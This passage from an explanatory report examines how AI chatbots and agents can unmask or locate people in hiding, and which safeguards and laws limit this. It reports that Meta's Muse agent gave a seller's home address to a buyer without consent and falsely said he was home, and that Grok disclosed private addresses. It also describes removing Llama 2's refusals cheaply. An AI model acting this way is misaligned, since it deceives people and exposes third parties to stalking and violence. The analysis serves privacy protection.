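Developers have been strictest about faces. OpenAI's system card (a published safety report) for GPT-4V, the 2023 model that let ChatGPT read images, says the company could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude refuses to name people in images. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a face search tool and decided not to release it. These decisions protect people less than they once did, because PimEyes and similar sites now offer the same kind of search.

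Developers have been more willing to let models work out where a photograph was taken. When users discovered in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was good at this, the company said the ability was useful for accessibility, research and emergency response, and that it had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. A rule about people in images would not protect the nurse if the picture showed only her kitchen.

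Another gap is that models can identify people by their writing style. Claude won't name a person from their face, but in tests by Desai and colleagues it identified who wrote more than half of a set of anonymous peer reviews. Refusing to identify people in photographs does little to protect a woman whose husband can paste in her forum posts instead.

### What the models do

Chatbots with similar policies behave very differently. In the Futurism test described earlier, Grok gave current home addresses for ten of the 33 people, out-of-date addresses for seven more and work addresses for four. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. Grok's addresses probably came from web pages that the other chatbots could also have found, so the chatbots seem to differ mainly in what each company trained its model to refuse. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 report on its deep research agent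 that it trains its models not to give out a private person's home address, even if it is online.

In early 2026, Grok also revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, according to CyberScoop. She said other AI systems had since copied the information across the internet. xAI could change how Grok answers future requests, but it could not retrieve those copies.

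It is harder to say how often an AI agent refuses a de-anonymization task. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no name for 22 of the 33 interviewed scientists, but they counted refusals together with failures to find anyone, so the agent may have refused anywhere from none to all 22 of those tasks. In their test on Hacker News users, it gave no name for only a quarter of the targets. Refusals may explain part of the difference, but the scientists' interviews may also have held fewer clues.

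### Meta's Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that sends emails, books travel and shops for its user, in September 2026. Within weeks, the news outlet Hunterbrook had spent two days testing whether Muse would find people by sensitive traits. According to Antipov's summary of the results, the reporters asked Muse to find undocumented immigrants, transgender schoolteachers, Iranian dissidents, immigration agents, military families about to move, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request.

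The agent read posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In some cases it also searched the web and supplied a full name or employer. It named one person whose identity news outlets had withheld for fear of harassment, and it linked a private Instagram profile to a real person. It sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but not consistently. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund can trade on its reporting, which gives Hunterbrook a motive to find problems at Meta. Hunterbrook also doesn't report how many of the matches the reporters could confirm.

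Muse's reach comes largely from the data it can search. Meta does not offer outside developers a general tool for searching Facebook and Instagram posts, so other companies' assistants can't search them as effectively. Meta could reduce the danger without changing the model, by stopping Muse from searching posts by sensitive trait or from matching a pseudonymous account to a name. These limits would also hinder a reporter tracing a network of fake accounts, and other tools could still find whatever is on the open web.

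Muse also collects information about people nobody has asked it to find. In another article, Antipov describes internal instructions, examined by *WIRED*, that tell Muse to keep a page on each important person in its user's life and update it about once an hour. A page can include where the person lives and works, important dates, recent quarrels and how close the relationship is. Muse draws on what the user tells it, public sources, and connected services such as a calendar. The instructions tell it to rely on evidence rather than guesses, which makes the pages more accurate and so more useful to a pursuer. Meta's services have about 3.9 billion users, according to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

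Suppose the nurse's sister, the only person who knows the new address, connects Muse to her email and calendar. Muse could then keep a page with the nurse's new town, her job and the date of the sister's next visit. The nurse never agreed to this and can't delete the page. If her husband guessed the sister's password or picked up her unlocked phone, he could read the page and would not need to search for the nurse.

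Muse has also given away its own user's address. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes a *Guardian* report about Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it. The agent agreed on a price, gave the buyer the address and falsely told him that Robb was at home. Robb knew nothing about the sale while the buyer and his family waited outside. Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." If a woman hiding from her husband sold something this way, he could get her address by posing as a buyer.

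Meta says it designed Muse with safety and privacy in mind. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, and a second agent, called Sentinel, controls Muse's internet access and is supposed to ask permission before sensitive actions. Users choose which services to connect and can delete what Muse remembers. In Robb's account, the permission step failed. The other protections are for the person using Muse and do nothing for the people it searches for or writes about.

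### Whether refusals are worth having

Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block de-anonymization, because it consists of ordinary summarizing, searching and ranking. A developer that refused all such tasks would be refusing much of what customers use language models for. One of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic, so the doubt comes partly from within the industry.

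A refusal that a determined person can get past may still be useful if it slows the search. Suppose safeguards add 15 minutes for each target. Someone who wants to unmask 10,000 forum users would need another 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, unless he could automate that step too. The same safeguards would delay a husband looking for one woman by only 15 minutes.

For him, it matters more whether he can do the work himself. A man with no technical skill may ask the chatbot on his phone, and if it refuses, he has to find another way. Some men will give up, particularly those acting on impulse late at night. Others will pay a people-search site a few dollars. So refusing to give out addresses protects the nurse only to the extent that the next-easiest method takes him money, effort or time.

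### Who else a refusal affects

Many people have good reasons to look someone up. A reporter may need a profile of an official, and a woman may want to check a man before a first date. A survivor of abuse may want to know whether her new address is online, but her request could look exactly like one from the man she fled.

A developer could ask an abuse victim to prove who she is, but her abuser may control her email account or have a copy of her passport. It would be safer to give each person only the information that the legitimate purpose requires.

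| Request | What a refusal could cost | A safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check a man before a date | She misses a conviction for violence | Whether his name, job and photographs fit together, and any convictions, but no address |
| Check one's own exposure | She never learns that a site lists her flat | How to search for herself and remove listings from the main people-search sites |
| Profile an official | The reporter misses a conflict of interest | The official's public work, companies and donations, but no home or children |
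| Ask who is in a photograph | A blind user misses what a sighted person would see | A description of the person and any printed caption, but no name from the face |

The last row comes from a real disagreement. According to OpenAI's 2023 report, blind users of Be My Eyes, an app that describes images, wanted to know what the people around them looked like. A model that refuses every request involving faces would deny them information that sighted people get by looking.

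These answers can still leak private information. A record of the nurse's protection order, for instance, could show which county she lives in, so the model would have to treat the victim in a court case differently from the offender. It would also have to tell whether "the official" in a request is a public figure or a school secretary whom the user has called an official.

In the study by Paleka and colleagues, volunteers read dossiers that an AI agent had compiled about them. According to 爱范儿, 42% of them thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% thought they should usually help, and the other 44% chose neither. If all 89 people who finished the questionnaire answered this question, the first two groups had only about 37 and 12 people, so either percentage could be off by several points. The volunteers had also agreed to be investigated, and people who would never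 agree to that might favor refusal more strongly.

### Watching accounts and checking identities

A request that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious alongside the rest of the account's history. A user might spend weeks complaining about the wife who left him, then ask about nurses' registers in three counties and the swim clubs nearby. Software that checks the account's history could connect these messages and alert the company's staff.

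Companies have caught some people this way. In October 2025 OpenAI reported closing accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another had wanted to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia. Such reports cover only the cases a company noticed, so they don't show what share it missed.

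As with a shelter's warning signs, most alarms would be false, because few users are pursuers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them are looking for someone who has fled. If the software flags 90% of those 10,000 but also one in every 1,000 other users, it flags 9,000 pursuers and about 100,000 other people. About 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to pursuers. If the company waited for a second, independent sign with the same error rates, it would flag 8,100 pursuers and about 100 others. But real signs are rarely independent. A mother looking for a missing daughter, for example, would probably set off both. A company can withhold addresses from an account after a weak sign, and close the account only if it has stronger evidence.

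The husband can also split his search among several companies so that none sees all of it. Monitoring reduces the privacy of people in hiding too, because a survivor who asks a chatbot for advice about her escape leaves a history that the company's software, and perhaps its staff, can read.

An identity check ties an account to a real person before a developer allows a risky use. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models. A developer could require the same check for agents that write dossiers on people, and approve newsrooms and missing-persons charities.

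The nurse's husband has a genuine ID and would pass the identity check. The check could still deter him, because the company could name him to the police if he hurt her. But it would not reliably stop a police officer with an official reason for access, like the officers who misused license-plate cameras to follow former partners. It would also exclude some people who need the tool, including reporters in countries where registering under their own name is dangerous.

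### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer can't see what users ask and has no accounts to close. Users can also remove the model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two other researchers reported that they had undone nearly all the refusals of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Meta's licenses forbid surveillance, but the company has no practical way to find out when someone breaks them on their own computer.

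Without web access, the three downloadable models that Wen and Li tested named far fewer people than the best setups with a search engine. To find a woman's current town, a model on a home computer still has to send queries to a search engine, a social network or a people-search site, each of which can limit or block automated queries. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms restrict how fast anyone can collect user data, watch for automated copying, and limit bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone copying a whole forum, but a search for one person might need only a few hundred pages, which is hard to tell apart from an evening of ordinary browsing.

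So a developer that publishes a model has to decide beforehand how dangerous it is, because it can't withdraw the copies later.

### Testing before release

Developers already test whether new models can help with cyberattacks before releasing them. Daniel Paleka and colleagues want them to test for intrusive investigations of ordinary people too, 爱范儿 reports. Three of the four researchers, Paleka, Simon Lermen and Florian Tramèr, had doubted in an earlier paper whether developers could block de-anonymization. The two positions are consistent, because a company that can't reliably prevent a misuse has more reason to know how well its model performs it.

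A useful test would imitate the searches developers want to prevent. A developer could recruit volunteers who had moved in the past year, give the agent what a former partner would know about each of them, and ask it to find their new addresses. Running the test with safeguards off would measure the agent's ability to find people, and running it again with them on would measure how much the safeguards prevent. A third run, with requests from reporters and from volunteers checking their own exposure, would measure how often the agent refuses people it should help.

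A company that spent little on the test would make its model look safer than it is, because the agent that competed with private investigators answered far more questions on its larger budget. A test with few volunteers could also miss rare successes. If the agent found none of 100 addresses, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean finding 30 of every 1,000 women whose husbands used it to search for them.

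A test of the model alone could also miss the main source of danger. Muse found people largely because Meta had connected it to posts on Meta's own networks, and a test without that connection would not have measured its effect. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test whenever they added a major tool or source of data. They would also be grading their own products unless an outside group ran the test or checked the results.

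### A block list of protected people

A government could give AI companies a list of protected witnesses, undercover officers and abuse survivors, and the companies could make their models refuse any question about them. The list would endanger the people on it, although using it seems simpler than judging each user's motives.

If the list contained new names, whoever stole it would know whom to look for. Every company that released an agent would need a copy. If ten companies each had a 2% chance per year of leaking the list, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

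If companies stored a scrambled version of each name, called a hash, nobody could directly turn it back into the name, but a thief could hash every name he could think of and look for matches. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion simple hashes per second, so it could try the names of all 330 million or so Americans in under a second. Slower hashes would delay him, but a gang that wanted to check only 40 names would hardly notice the delay.

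The gang may not have to steal the list, because the model's refusals would reveal who is on it, much as an "access restricted" notice would at a licence office. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Users quickly found other names with the same effect, including those of an American law professor and an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false statements. The gang could likewise ask about each of its 40 associates and see which one the model refused to discuss.

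Adding decoys to the list would not help much. Suppose a government hid 20,000 protected people among 2 million randomly chosen American adults, or about 0.8% of all adults. If one of the 40 associates is an undercover officer whose cover name is on the list, the model would refuse to discuss the officer and, on average, only 0.3 of the other 39. Anyone it refused to discuss would have about a 77% chance of being the officer.

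A stolen list of old names would be less dangerous, since a pursuer already knows the old name. But a refusal would still confirm that the woman he is looking for has government protection, and it would not stop him from asking about a face, a forum account or her sister. Blocking a common name would also block questions about hundreds of other people. If Meta let people opt out of Muse's pages, it would face the same problem, because it would need a record of who had opted out, and the people with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to opt out.

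A developer can avoid keeping a list of protected people by treating all private people alike. If a model never gives out anyone's home address or names the owner of a pseudonymous account, it answers questions about a witness the same way it answers questions about her neighbor. Few of the legitimate requests described above need either kind of information. The rule would also cover the nurse, who has never asked any government to put her on a list.

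## Which laws limit the data and the search tools?

Laws now limit what data brokers may sell and how companies may build face search tools. Few restrict a private individual searching for someone until the searcher threatens or harms that person. Some recent proposals and rules make hiding harder by requiring people to hand over identity documents and addresses they could previously keep private.

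### One deletion request for every broker

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets any resident send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website called DROP. Brokers have had to honor these requests since August 1, 2026. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, says in its guide *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) that a request takes less than ten minutes and replaces hundreds of separate ones.

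The website hashes the details a person enters, such as a phone number and email address. Each broker hashes its own records the same way and deletes the ones that match. By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). In about the first two months, at least one broker deleted information about 99% of them, and 100 or more brokers did so for 70%. These figures don't show how many people are now hard to find, since a single remaining listing can reveal an address.

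A "Record not found" result may mean that a broker has no record or that it failed to match one. If several people share the details in a request, the broker may keep the data and only has to stop selling it. This could happen to a nurse who enters an email address she shared with her husband. An email account he can't open would be safer, because anyone with her access code can edit the request, and the agency sends lost codes by email.

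A request also covers data that a broker collects later, so a woman fleeing a violent partner doesn't have to repeat it. But brokers only have to check for requests every 45 days and can take up to 90 days to act on one, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If she signs up on the day she flees, she may wait three months for brokers to act, and the danger from her partner is often greatest during that time. If she changes her name, phone number and email address, she has to add the new ones to her request, or brokers may not recognize new records as hers.

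Deletion removes only some copies of the data. According to *California DROP Starts August 1 with Ongoing Deletion Duties*, a summary by the compliance company Kaamel, a broker must pass the instruction to its service providers and contractors. But a husband who bought a report in July still has it. Brokers can also keep information from public records, such as deeds and court files, and address confidentiality programs can't recall those records either.

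The fines are high enough to matter. A broker that ignores requests owes $200 per person per day, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, so ignoring all 550,000 requests for one day could cost $110 million. Failing to register costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. In September the agency fined a Virginia broker $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the daily rate. Independent audits of brokers don't start until 2028, so for now the agency depends heavily on what brokers report about themselves.

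### Daniel's Law

In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge found the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, through people-search sites. He killed her son Daniel and shot her husband. In response, New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets certain officials demand that a business stop disclosing their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers.

| | California's Delete Act | New Jersey's Daniel's Law |
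|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any resident | Police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families |
| What the company must do | Delete the record | Stop disclosing the address or number |
| Time allowed | Up to 90 days | 10 days |
| Main enforcement | Fines from a state agency | Lawsuits for damages |
| Public records | Brokers may keep them | The law also restricts property records |

Few officers would sue hundreds of companies on their own. Instead, about 19,000 people have signed up with Atlas Data Privacy, according to a federal appeals court opinion posted by New Jersey Courts. Atlas sends the demands, takes over its subscribers' legal claims and shares any damages with them. This makes the law much harder to ignore and gives Atlas a financial interest in finding violations.

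Daniel's Law does not cover the nurse, although her husband is more likely to come looking for her than a stranger is to attack most officials. If he were a New Jersey police officer, he could use the law to have his address removed, but after a divorce she could not use it to have hers removed. Extending the law to abuse survivors would close this gap, but only if the courts uphold the law.

### The free-speech objection

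American courts usually protect people who publish true information they obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's full name. The sheriff's department had put the name in its press room by mistake, and the attacker was still free. Data brokers argue that an address is also a fact, and that a law singling out addresses restricts speech because of its content. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the law is the narrowest way to achieve a compelling goal.

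EPIC (2025) answered, in a brief supporting New Jersey, that courts apply at most a more lenient test to laws on the commercial disclosure of personal information. The New Jersey Attorney General (2025) added that laws protecting privacy at home have long coexisted with the First Amendment. The main question is whether selling a dossier is more like publishing a newspaper or selling any other product.

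Courts have so far split over Daniel's Law. A federal court upheld New Jersey's version in general, and in April 2026 one upheld it as applied to a campaign fundraising firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). On October 27 a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version. According to Smalley's *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (2026), the judges objected that the law restricted speech by topic, let officials sue without first asking a company to remove the data, and made companies liable even if they didn't know they were breaking it.

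New Jersey's law requires a request first, which makes it easier to defend. But on August 12 the state's highest court ruled that a company can be liable whatever its state of mind, so it could owe damages for an honest failure to match "J. Smith" with "Jane Smith". Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reported that, according to First Amendment experts, the ruling had probably doomed the law. In September, a federal appeals court was still considering whether the law is constitutional and refused to pause the lawsuits in the meantime. A law for abuse survivors would probably stand a better chance if it punished only companies that knowingly ignored a request.

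Free-speech rights can also help keep addresses private. In August another federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that forced delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' emails and home addresses. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had argued against the law on both free-speech and privacy grounds, called the ruling a victory (WLF, 2026). The constitutional difference is that New York's law forced companies to disclose information, while New Jersey's stops them from disclosing it.

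### The case for open records

Address laws can also shield officials from scrutiny. *The Price of Fear* (Devine, 2026), a New Jersey opinion piece, argues that Daniel's Law has made real estate records less transparent and protects an ever-growing class of government employees. Property records let a reporter check whether a judge owns land beside a project she is ruling on, or whether an assessor has undervalued a police chief's house.

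Part of this conflict comes from treating a record as either public or secret. A county could let anyone look up who owns a particular house but stop the public from searching by the owner's name. The reporter could still check the land beside the project, but a stalker with only a name could not get an address from the county. Title companies, which need to search by name, could do so through accounts that log each search. This would restore some of the practical obscurity that American courts recognized in paper records. The restriction would not help if brokers had already copied the whole register. A reporter looking for everything a mayor owns would also need permission from the officials she might be investigating.

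### Face databases

European regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, which built its face search service by collecting photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands total nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), a Reuters report. The Dutch fine alone was €30.5 million. Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom, and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of the fines. The company claimed more than 60 billion images in 2025 and now claims more than 70 billion, so the regulators have not stopped its collection from growing.

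Clearview challenged the regulators in court only in Britain, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. A British tribunal first sided with the company over a £7.5 million fine, ruling that its work for foreign police was outside UK data law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law does apply, and Clearview appealed. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argued a year later that its technology doesn't monitor anyone's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business.

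Collecting privacy fines is slow even from companies with large European offices. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Courts can eventually reach those companies' assets in Ireland. Clearview has no European office, so the privacy group Noyb has turned to criminal law in Austria, where Clearview's executives could face jail.

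Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban doesn't directly cover searching an existing database, and it doesn't cover collecting pictures of one particular person. An individual using AI for purely personal reasons is exempt from the Act's duties on users, and EU data protection law has a similar exception for household activities. Both exceptions are meant to let people keep address books and sort family photographs without legal advice. A husband who tracks down someone who fled him and publishes nothing might try to rely on them, though a court could well decide that this isn't a household activity.

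Illinois has had more effect on Clearview than European regulators have, because Clearview is an American company and could not ignore an American court. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. To settle a lawsuit under the act, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private buyers in the United States. So the nurse's husband cannot lawfully buy access to Clearview, though he can still use a public face search site that operates from another country.

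### Stalking and doxxing

Prosecutors can charge the husband himself, but usually late. The main US federal stalking law requires them to prove that he intended to harm, harass or intimidate his victim, and that he acted at least twice in a way that frightened her or could be expected to cause her serious distress. A record of him typing her name into a chatbot may show what he was planning, but police would rarely learn of it before he turned up at her door, so it would mainly help to convict him afterwards.

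Doxxing laws mostly punish publication. A US federal law makes it a crime to publish the home address of a federal officer, juror or witness with intent to threaten them or to help someone else commit violence. A gang member who finds a witness's address and sends it privately to a gunman has not published it, so prosecutors would need a different charge, such as conspiracy to murder.

Since January 2024, Dutch law has made it a crime to obtain someone's identifying data in order to frighten them or cause them serious trouble. Police who find an AI-written dossier on a man's phone could therefore act before he used or published it. They would still have to prove that intent, and he might claim he only wanted to see his daughter.

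A judge could avoid the question of motive by using a protection order to bar the husband from searching for his wife or asking any person or AI system to do it. The search itself would then breach the order. He would know that before he started, and the chatbot company would have a clear reason to close his account if anyone reported him. Such an order could not help a woman who never went to court, or one hiding from a person she can't name.

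### Police and intelligence agencies

Most of these laws apply less strictly to governments. The Illinois law exempts state and local agencies and the contractors working for them. The EU's ban on face scraping applies to police, but the AI Act as a whole doesn't cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, such as an intelligence service's search for another country's informer.

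In the United States, agencies can also buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end this practice, but the Senate did not. California at least makes the trade more visible by requiring brokers to report whether they shared data in the past year with the federal government, a state, police, certain foreign countries or developers of generative AI. According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), the agency has found brokers giving false answers and fines them $200 for each day a false entry stays in the registry.

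The legal limits that Paleka and colleagues call for would bind governments as well as private users. In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked Congress to ban all government use of face surveillance. Police object to bans because face search helps them find fugitives and missing children. A ban would also stop a witness protection program from using face search to check whether its clients are exposed.

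A warrant requirement would leave those uses possible and make mass profiling labor-intensive again. If each of 10,000 AI-written dossiers needed a warrant that took an officer four hours to prepare and a judge half an hour to read, the warrants would take 45,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's full-time work. Better AI would not reduce that time much unless police let AI write the applications and judges approved them without reading them. The requirement would do little to stop an officer from searching for his former partner, because he would not apply for a warrant.

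### Rules that create new identity records

Some lawmakers are trying to shrink the supply of addresses, but a US regulator may add to it. In spring 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that phone companies collect and keep the name, physical address, government ID number and another phone number of every new and renewing customer, to help stop illegal robocalls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a proposed penalty of $2,500 per call for companies that break the rules.

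The proposal responds to real harm from phone and text fraud. The National Consumer Law Center and other consumer groups support stronger checks. In 2025, people defrauded by phone call lost a median of $1,835, and those defrauded by text lost a median of $1,000, according to NCLC (2026). Most of the FCC's robocall investigations involved resold numbers, which can hide who is calling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

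Advocates for abuse survivors object that the rule would remove one of the few ways to get a phone that nobody can trace. Sixteen groups told the FCC that a survivor should not have to create "a record that leads back to their door" to get a phone, Bode (2026) reported for the technology site Techdirt. They cited a 2021 T-Mobile breach that exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people. The International Center for Law & Economics, which focuses on the cost to business, also warned that fixed ID requirements would deny or delay service to survivors. The nurse, for example, may have left her ID in the house she fled.

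Phone companies would keep the records for as long as someone was a customer and for four years afterwards. If the nurse stayed with one company for six years, it would hold her details for ten. If it had a 1% chance of a breach each year, the chance that her details leaked at some point would be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A corrupt employee could also look her up. The proposal fits badly with the federal law that lets her leave her husband's phone plan, since she would have to give her new address to get a plan of her own.

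EFF (2026) and others argued that collecting every customer's details would not stop high-volume callers. The FCC could instead require ID only from customers who want to make more than, for example, 500 calls a day, which almost no one in hiding does. Scammers might respond by spreading their calls over many small accounts, so companies would have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The FCC has also asked how it should define a physical address. It could accept the substitute addresses that state confidentiality programs provide with little downside, but this would not help women who have not enrolled or who live in states without a program.

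Online age checks, which are meant to protect children, create a similar record. Britain has required pornography sites to check users' ages since July 2025, about half of US states have comparable laws, and Australia bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. To prove her age, an adult may have to show her face or an ID to a company that also knows her pseudonym. In October 2025 the chat service Discord reported that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age disputes. The danger to a survivor is greatest if she needs an age check to read or write about sexual violence, because a leaked record could then connect her face with what she wrote.

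Websites need to know only whether a user is old enough. In 2025 the European Commission published the design of an app that confirms this without passing on a name or date of birth. The app still has to check each user's age once, so users have to trust whoever does the check, but the website never receives their ID and can't lose it.
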